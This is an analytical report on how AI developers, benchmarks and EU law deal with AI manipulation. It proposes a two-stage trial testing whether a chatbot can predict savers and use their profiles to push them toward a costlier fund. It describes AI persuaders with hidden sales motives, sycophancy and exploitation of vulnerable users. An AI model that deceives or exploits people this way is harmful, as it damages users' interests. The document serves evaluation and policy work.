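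None of Google's published tests of Gemini 3 Pro gave the model a profile of the person it was talking to, so they couldn't measure the effect of personalisation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google plans to study audio, video, images and models that can take actions. Google is also looking for ethical ways to test influence over deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible.

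### What happens when a model reaches the threshold

Crossing the alert threshold would not stop a release. Google would assess how close the model was to the critical level and write a response plan, usually with extra safeguards. If Google decided that the risk was acceptable and the model was still far from the critical level, it could change the threshold instead.

A model that reached the critical level itself would need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google released it publicly. Google could add safeguards such as monitoring, further safety training or checks on users' identities. It could also consider whether competitors already offered equally capable models with weaker protection, because its own release would then add less risk. If every company reasoned this way, all of them could release manipulative models, even though the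 reasoning is reasonable for one company.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Those pages cover threat models, the assessment against the critical level for manipulation, elicitation and independent testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse covers cyberattacks and weapons but not manipulation. A model that reached the critical level for manipulation would also need tested safeguards, so Google probably judged that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached it.

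xAI treats manipulation the same way as Google. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a dual-use capability, meaning one with both helpful and harmful uses.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's former threshold came closer to describing exploitation than Google's does. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated persuasion as low, medium, high or critical. A model was rated critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI committed not to release a model that was still rated high or critical with safeguards in place.

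The tests behind these ratings varied in quality. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o changed people's political opinions more than human-written material did. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated its persuasion as medium. In another test, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, played a con artist trying to get money from another model. GPT-4.5 did well by asking for very small amounts, though a real person might have ended the conversation.

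In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It said it would address persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The new framework tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria. One is that the harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

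Critics thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it made little sense when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, told the magazine that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

OpenAI's criteria suit weapons better than commercial persuasion. A chatbot that took $100 a year from each of 300,000 savers would fall far below the limit, and a saver can usually sell a bad fund. OpenAI can reasonably keep a framework for catastrophes separate from its other rules, but those rules don't fill the gap. A ban on political campaigning doesn't protect someone choosing a fund, and rules for model behaviour don't measure how strongly a model can influence people. The change therefore removed a commitment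 to measure that influence without replacing it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test the treatment of users

OpenAI still measures some related behaviour. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, the company added sycophancy tests to its launch process. In October 2025, it said it would add tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety testing of future models.

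A test of emotional reliance checks whether the model encourages an unhealthy attachment, for example by agreeing with a user who says they prefer it to their friends. On a set of difficult conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. The test measures the model's propensity to encourage attachment, which matters for exploitation because an attached user may be easier to steer. But the graders score the model's replies, so the 97% doesn't show whether real users became less dependent.

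Anthropic has also declined to set a threshold. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but said that researchers did not yet understand AI persuasion well enough for the company to make commitments about it. That is a fair description of the science, but Google set an exploratory level despite the same uncertainty.

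Anthropic's system cards instead report propensity, or how Claude tends to behave. In an automated audit, one model plays a user in many scenarios while another checks Claude's behavior for problems such as deceiving the user, flattering them or encouraging their delusions. The audit is better suited to testing for manipulation than a list of single questions, because the simulated user can respond and apply pressure. But it doesn't measure Claude's effect on people.

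Anthropic also tests how Claude responds to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. In results it published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The two sets differ in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, reporting only the single-message result would give a much too optimistic picture.

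These wellbeing tests check whether a model recognises distress and responds with care. The saver's chatbot could do both and still recommend the expensive fund. To catch that, testers would need to give the model a reason to exploit the user, such as a commission, and compare the advice it gives calm customers with the advice it gives frightened ones.

### Tests in Shanghai, Beijing and London

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, placed most of the models it tested in a warning zone for persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones for each risk:

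- Green means that a developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow means that the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- Red means that the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

A model enters the yellow zone when it crosses a "yellow line", an early warning based on a concrete way it could cause harm. A red line marks an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable. The laboratory tested 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. None crossed any red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for persuasion than older ones.

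The persuasion test measured whether a model could significantly shift the opinion of a person or another model through dialogue. This tests efficacy, though shifting a model's opinion is weaker evidence than shifting a person's. The laboratory describes manipulation as influence that is unfair or not transparent, and often against the target's interests, but it counts a significant shift as success. A model that corrected people's mistaken beliefs about vaccines could therefore score as badly as one that spread them.

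Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro and the laboratory's verdict on most models could both be right, even about the same model, because the two organisations set very different thresholds. A model can enter the yellow zone by influencing people effectively, but it reaches Google's critical level only if severe harm is also likely. The yellow rating doesn't bind the companies whose models the laboratory tested.

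Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, give a similar warning in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Their benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk, and its "social" category includes manipulation, deception and flattery. Nearly all the models did well on traditional subjects such as hate speech and privacy but showed much higher risks in the social category. Tong and colleagues think developers have trained models mainly to avoid suspicious wording, which would do little to prevent politely worded manipulation. The benchmark measures how models behave, so it can't show how much they would influence people.

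The UK AI Security Institute has much stronger evidence on how well AI systems persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) preregistered (recorded their plans in advance for) all four experiments that included champion debaters and fundraisers. But British law sets no level of persuasiveness at which a developer must act, so no one has to change a model even when the Institute shows that it persuades people better than a world champion.

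### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, and the bans were still in force in late 2026. Breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans directly concern exploitation.

The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if a system substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

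Neither ban requires proof that the company meant to cause harm, because each applies to a system with the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour. The European Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The Act is therefore better suited than Google's misuse threshold to a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

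The saver would still have trouble using either ban. Hiding the commission and inventing a deadline could count as deceptive techniques, but she would have to show that she wouldn't have bought the expensive fund anyway, which nobody can observe. A regulator could show an effect on savers as a group with a randomised trial, either its own or the company's. An extra $100 a year also might not count as significant harm, although losing most of her $10,000 probably would.

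The second ban's list of vulnerabilities also omits anxiety and inexperience with investing, though old age and severe poverty could qualify. A chatbot that finds susceptible people through their writing style might therefore exploit a weakness that the list doesn't cover. The first ban could still apply if the chatbot manipulated or deceived them.

### Why the emotion-recognition ban doesn't cover text

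The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from the content of written text, but it can cover inferring them from the rhythm of a person's typing, which is a physical characteristic.

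This distinction makes sense for a law about bodily surveillance, but it leaves out much of what a chatbot can learn. Oded and colleagues found that models could follow people's emotions from transcripts alone. An employer barred from using a camera to detect a worker's fear could get similar information from the worker's messages. Other laws, such as data protection laws, might still prevent this.

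The ban covers only work and education, so it wouldn't protect the saver, who is a customer, even if the chatbot measured her pulse. In other settings, the Act generally treats biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, and the main duties for these systems had not begun to apply by late 2026.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a test of exploitation before release. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must assess them for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

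The code describes harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. It is the only rule or framework covered here that names the use of knowledge about individuals as part of the risk. But it focuses on large populations and important decisions, so a developer could reasonably prioritise elections over investment funds.

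Signatories to the code must use state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects, and must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The code doesn't require them to run trials on people or to compare results from a person's own profile with results from a shuffled one. A developer could therefore test persuasion on simulated users and set its own limit for an acceptable result.

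Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter that covers these risks. Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, three months after it had removed persuasion from its own tracked categories. Companies send their full risk reports to the Commission's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may not learn how the companies tested for manipulation. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which gives it more leverage to demand better tests.

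## How should a claim of individual prediction and exploitation be tested?

Suppose the company behind the saver's chatbot repeats its claim of 93% accuracy, and a consumer group adds that the chatbot uses this ability to sell frightened savers the expensive fund. Each claim needs its own experiment. Stage one tests whether the chatbot can predict what individual savers will choose. Stage two tests whether information about a saver helps the chatbot push her towards a worse choice. A chatbot can pass either test without passing the other, so testers should run stage two whatever the result of stage one.

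Researchers have already used most parts of this test in separate studies. The proposals here are to join the two stages, run all four versions of the adviser in one trial, compare the chatbot with a saver's own past choices, have it rank savers in advance by how easily it could sway them, and set the specific limits on harm.

### Stage one: predicting new savers

The testers recruit 1,000 savers who have never used the chatbot. Each saver makes 20 practice choices about money, then talks to the chatbot for half an hour. A week later, they make 10 new decisions, such as whether to move cash into a fund after bad news about inflation. The company can set up the chatbot however it thinks will work best, but must then leave it unchanged. Before the savers decide, the chatbot gives a probability for each option, and an independent team keeps these predictions in a dated file.

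Before anyone takes part, the testers publish the ten decisions, the main score and the rule for excluding careless answers. Exclusions can matter when results are close. Caffier and colleagues dropped 9% of the people who finished their first study for giving the same rating throughout each appeal.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, provide the best example to follow at this stage. They registered their main scores in advance and stated which analyses they added later. They also removed survey questions that overlapped with their interviews. The savers should answer everything again two weeks later, as their participants did, so that the repeat answers give an estimate of the noise ceiling.

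Ten decisions from each of 1,000 savers make 10,000 predictions, but these aren't worth 10,000 independent ones if some savers are harder to predict than others. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that differences between people accounted for about 5% of the variation in a GPT-4.1 predictor's errors. If the chatbot's errors clustered to the same degree, the 10,000 predictions would carry as much information as about 6,800 independent ones:

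effective number = total predictions ÷ (1 + (predictions per person − 1) × share of variation between people)

That is enough to measure an accuracy of 93% to within about 0.6 percentage points. The testers would need more questions to find out how the chatbot would do on different decisions.

### What the chatbot has to beat

Here are some invented results:

| Predictor | What it uses | Accuracy |
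|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Other savers' choices | 62% |
| Close friend | Years of knowing the saver | 68% |
| Group-average model | The saver's age, income and similar facts | 70% |
| Saver's own past choices | Her most similar practice choice | 74% |
| Chatbot | Her practice choices and conversation | 78% |
| Saver herself, two weeks later | Her own judgement | 84% |

The company could truthfully report a normalised accuracy of 93%, because the chatbot's 78% accuracy is 93% of her own 84% consistency. But the chatbot is only 4 points more accurate than a rule that assumes she will do what she did last time. That rule already closes 12 of the 22 points between guessing the most common answer and matching her own consistency.

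The group-average model predicts the typical choice of people who resemble the saver. Testers should build it from other savers' data and make it as good as they can, because comparison with a weak model would make the chatbot look better than it is. When Park and colleagues used decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, to predict people's survey answers from their demographics and their answers to other questions, the trees got 72.6% right, almost as many as Claude Opus 5.5 did with interviews and surveys. The trees had an advantage because they learned from other people's answers to the same questions, but a company selling predictions about savers could do that too.

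A close friend's predictions of a saver's choices show how much someone can learn about her by knowing her for years. Medical researchers have a method for testing such predictions, because doctors often ask a relative what an unconscious patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives. The patients chose treatments for imagined emergencies, and their representatives separately predicted those choices. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review that put representatives' accuracy at 68%, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly improve it. A different review found that relatives did better when researchers told them to predict the patient's own choice. The saver's friend should get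 the same instruction, since he may otherwise report what he would advise.

People can also score well at predicting someone's choice without knowing that person, if nearly everyone chooses the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, representatives were right 96% of the time about whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18. Testers should therefore run a pilot and drop any decision that nearly all savers make the same way.

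Beating a friend wouldn't prove the chatbot had extraordinary insight, because much simpler programs have done it. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) found a correlation of 0.56 between people's personality scores and a program's predictions from their Facebook Likes, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements. If scores follow bell curves, the program would correctly pick which of two people scores higher about 69% of the time, and the friends about 66%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, only a spouse rivalled the program when it had enough Likes.

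Predicting the saver's choices better than a stranger does would be too easy a test. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A model can do this by knowing what most people want, so the testers could also run the chatbot without any information about the saver and see how much worse it does.

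### Stage two: four advisers

Stage two uses new savers, because those from stage one might guess its purpose. The testers interview each saver and use the interview to write a profile. A few days later, the saver receives $10, talks to an adviser, and chooses one of two funds to put the money in. The funds hold the same investments, but one charges $1 more, so choosing it does the saver a small but clear harm.

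The higher fee should be randomly assigned to one of the fund names, in case savers like one name better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a study of 2,012 people who each chose an e-book, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) similarly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so differences in quality couldn't explain why people chose them. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% of people chose one. When it was told to promote them, 61% did. Comparing the promoting chatbot only with a search page (22%) could not have shown whether people were responding to the sales pitch or to the chat format.

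The testers assign each saver at random to one of four advisers, all based on the same model:

- a neutral adviser, with instructions to help the saver
- a persuader without a profile, with instructions to sell the expensive fund
- a persuader with the saver's true profile
- a persuader with a shuffled profile, which belongs to another randomly chosen saver.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* is a precedent for comparing a neutral adviser with one that has a hidden motive. But every agent in the trial, including the neutral one, received the participant's personality scores, so the trial can't show what the scores added. Caffier and colleagues compared correct, missing and wrong profiles, but in short written appeals rather than conversations.

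Apart from the profile, the three persuaders should have the same instructions, including one to adapt to whatever the saver tells them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) shows how to hold the rest of the conversation constant. It personalised an AI's style and the framing of its arguments about investments, but kept the recommendation, evidence and order of the argument the same.

Suppose 30% of savers choose the expensive fund after talking to the neutral adviser, 35% after the persuader without a profile, 37.5% after the one with the true profile and 35% after the one with the shuffled profile:

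| Comparison | Difference (points) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No profile − neutral | 5 | The effect of trying to sell, including anything the persuader learns while talking |
| True profile − no profile | 2.5 | What the owner gains by giving the persuader profiles |
| True profile − shuffled profile | 2.5 | How much it matters that the profile is the saver's own |
| Shuffled profile − no profile | 0 | The effect of tailoring to somebody else |
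| True profile − neutral | 7.5 | The total effect of the persuader that has a profile |

Two thirds of the 7.5 points come from a sales pitch that doesn't require a profile, so a company would overstate the effect of personalisation if it advertised the full 7.5.

### How many savers stage two needs

Testers usually choose a sample large enough to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is:

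people per group = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of harmful choices in the two groups, and 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Harmful choices in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | About 40 |
| 30% and 40% | About 350 |
| 30% and 35% | About 1,370 |
| 35% and 37.5% | About 5,800 |

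Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. This is why about 39 people per group were enough to detect the very large effect in the trial of hidden motives, and why small trials provide little evidence about personalisation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* had 60 people in each of four groups. For a yes-or-no choice like the saver's, two groups of that size would have 80% power only if the share of harmful choices rose from 30% to about 54%. The study also measured people before and after the conversation, which should make it more sensitive than this, but probably not enough to detect a gain of 2.5 points.

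The 30% for the neutral adviser is a guess based on the hidden-motives trial's two conflicting figures, 28.3% and 35.8%. To detect a 5-point increase, testers would need about 1,330 people per group at the lower rate and 1,480 at the higher one, so the discrepancy has little effect on the sample size.

It matters more that the true profile must beat both the shuffled profile and no profile. With 5,800 people per group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting each difference but only about a 69% chance of detecting both. Raising the chance of detecting both to 80% takes about 7,300 people in each of the three persuader groups. The neutral group needs only about 730 because its expected difference from the persuader groups is larger, so the total is about 22,600.

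Hackenburg and colleagues tested the persuasiveness of AI on 76,977 people, so a trial with 22,600 savers is possible, but profiling them could be expensive. Park and colleagues paid people $60 for a two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying all the savers would cost almost $1.4 million. Much shorter interviews would probably be enough, since the simulations lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted most of each transcript. Profiles based only on age and gender would be cheaper still, but too limited for a fair test.

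### Vulnerable savers

Suppose 5% of savers panic easily, and the true profile raises the share of them who make a harmful choice from 30% to 50% but has no effect on anyone else. Across all savers, the share rises from 30% to 31%. Testers would need about 33,000 people per group to detect this in a general sample. If they recruited only savers who panic easily, they would need about 90 per group. Finding 90 such savers for each group might mean screening 1,800 people, but a short questionnaire costs much less than a full trial.

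Researchers have recruited vulnerable groups before. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, they invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", contacted older adults by post, email and phone about supposed unusual activity on their files, and recorded who responded and how. A trial of chatbots could recruit older savers, people in debt and people with little investing experience, with enough people in each group to analyze its results separately.

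This works only for weaknesses that the testers think of. To look for others, they can have the chatbot rank all the savers in stage two, before the random assignment, by how much it predicts its messages will change their choices. If the ranking is accurate, the true profile should have a larger effect on savers near the top. With 7,300 savers per group, about 730 in each would come from the top tenth, enough to detect a rise from 30% to about 37% among them. Unlike stage one, this tests whether the chatbot can predict its own influence.

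### Ethical limits

Telling the savers exactly how the persuader works would spoil the test, but they still have to agree to take part. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had already agreed to join studies involving deception. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* went further by telling participants that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others", without mentioning that the researchers would send them fake phishing emails.

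It would be better to tell all the savers in advance that the adviser may try to influence them and that the researchers will explain the details afterwards. This warning may not weaken the effect much. When Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant.

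The savers must not lose real money, so everyone should receive the full $10 at the end, whichever fund they chose. When profiles are shuffled, the persuader might mention one saver's divorce to another, so testers should remove names and identifying details from all the profiles and ask the savers' permission to use them this way.

Each saver then needs a debriefing that fully explains what happened. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* sent phishing emails to a ministry's employees and debriefed everyone the day after the last email. The debriefing covered the purpose and design of the research, the protection of their data and where to send questions. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood.

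In the debriefing, researchers should tell the savers which fund is cheaper and then let them choose again. After people learned about the persuasion, Salvi and colleagues let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, though most people who had kept it the first time kept it again. If many savers switched to the cheaper fund, this would be good evidence that the persuader had moved them towards something they didn't want. If they stayed with the expensive one, they might still prefer it, or they might not want to admit a mistake.

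An independent monitor should be able to end any conversation in which a saver becomes distressed, and to close a whole group if complaints pass a preset limit. The testers also need a rule for stopping early if the answer is already clear. If they checked the results at five evenly spaced points and stopped the first time a difference reached 5% significance, they would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm, so they should require stronger evidence at each check.

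The hidden-motives trial published the prompts for its manipulative agents, on the grounds that other scientists need them to repeat the work and that elaborate strategies had added little to a hidden goal. The second reason would fail if stage two found that the true profile made a large difference, because instructions for using it would then help a swindler. The testers should publish the design, scores and results, but give only vetted researchers the persuaders' prompts, any specially trained model and the list of tactics that worked on each type of person.

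These limits make the test less like real life. A saver may think less carefully about $10 than about her pension, which could make her easier to sway, or she may have no strong fears for the persuader to use. The hidden-motives trial excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. Doing the same here would protect them but leave out some of those most at risk. Including them would require closer monitoring and perhaps an even weaker persuader.

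A test of one conversation also can't measure an AI's influence after months of trust. Longer exposure doesn't always increase influence, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports, but people may defend their politics more firmly than their choice of fund. The results also might not apply in other countries, since Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

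### What each result would show

In the table, "no gain" means the trial has ruled out a gain of 2 points from profiles. With 7,300 savers per group, a measured difference of zero would rule out that gain, because the 95% range would extend about 1.5 points on either side of zero.

| Stage one: prediction | Stage two: harmful choices | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accurate, but no better than the most common answer | Not yet run | The 93% is no evidence that the chatbot can tell savers apart |
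| More accurate than savers' own second answers | Not yet run | Check for leaked answers and one-sided decisions before believing the score |
| Beats the group-average model but not past choices | Not yet run | The chatbot predicts individuals, but no better than a simple record of their habits |
| Beats every comparison | No persuader beats the neutral adviser | It predicts individuals but can't steer this decision |
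| Any result | Persuaders beat the neutral adviser, with no gain from the true profile | It can cause harm with a general sales pitch, without knowing the person |
| Any result | True profile beats the shuffled one but not the missing one | It responds to the profile, but its general pitch works as well |
| Any result | True profile beats the missing one but not the shuffled one | Having a profile changes how it argues, but there is no sign that knowing this person helps |
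| Fails to beat the group-average model | True profile beats both | Knowing the person increases its influence, and stage one tested the wrong predictions |
| Beats every comparison | True profile beats both | It predicts individuals, and knowing them helps it move them towards a worse choice |
| Beats every comparison | True profile beats both, and an honest seller with the same profile that discloses the commission sells far less | Exploitation is likely if the conversations also show it using savers' fears or weaknesses |
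| Any result | Differences too uncertain to rule out a gain or a loss | The trial was too small to settle the question |
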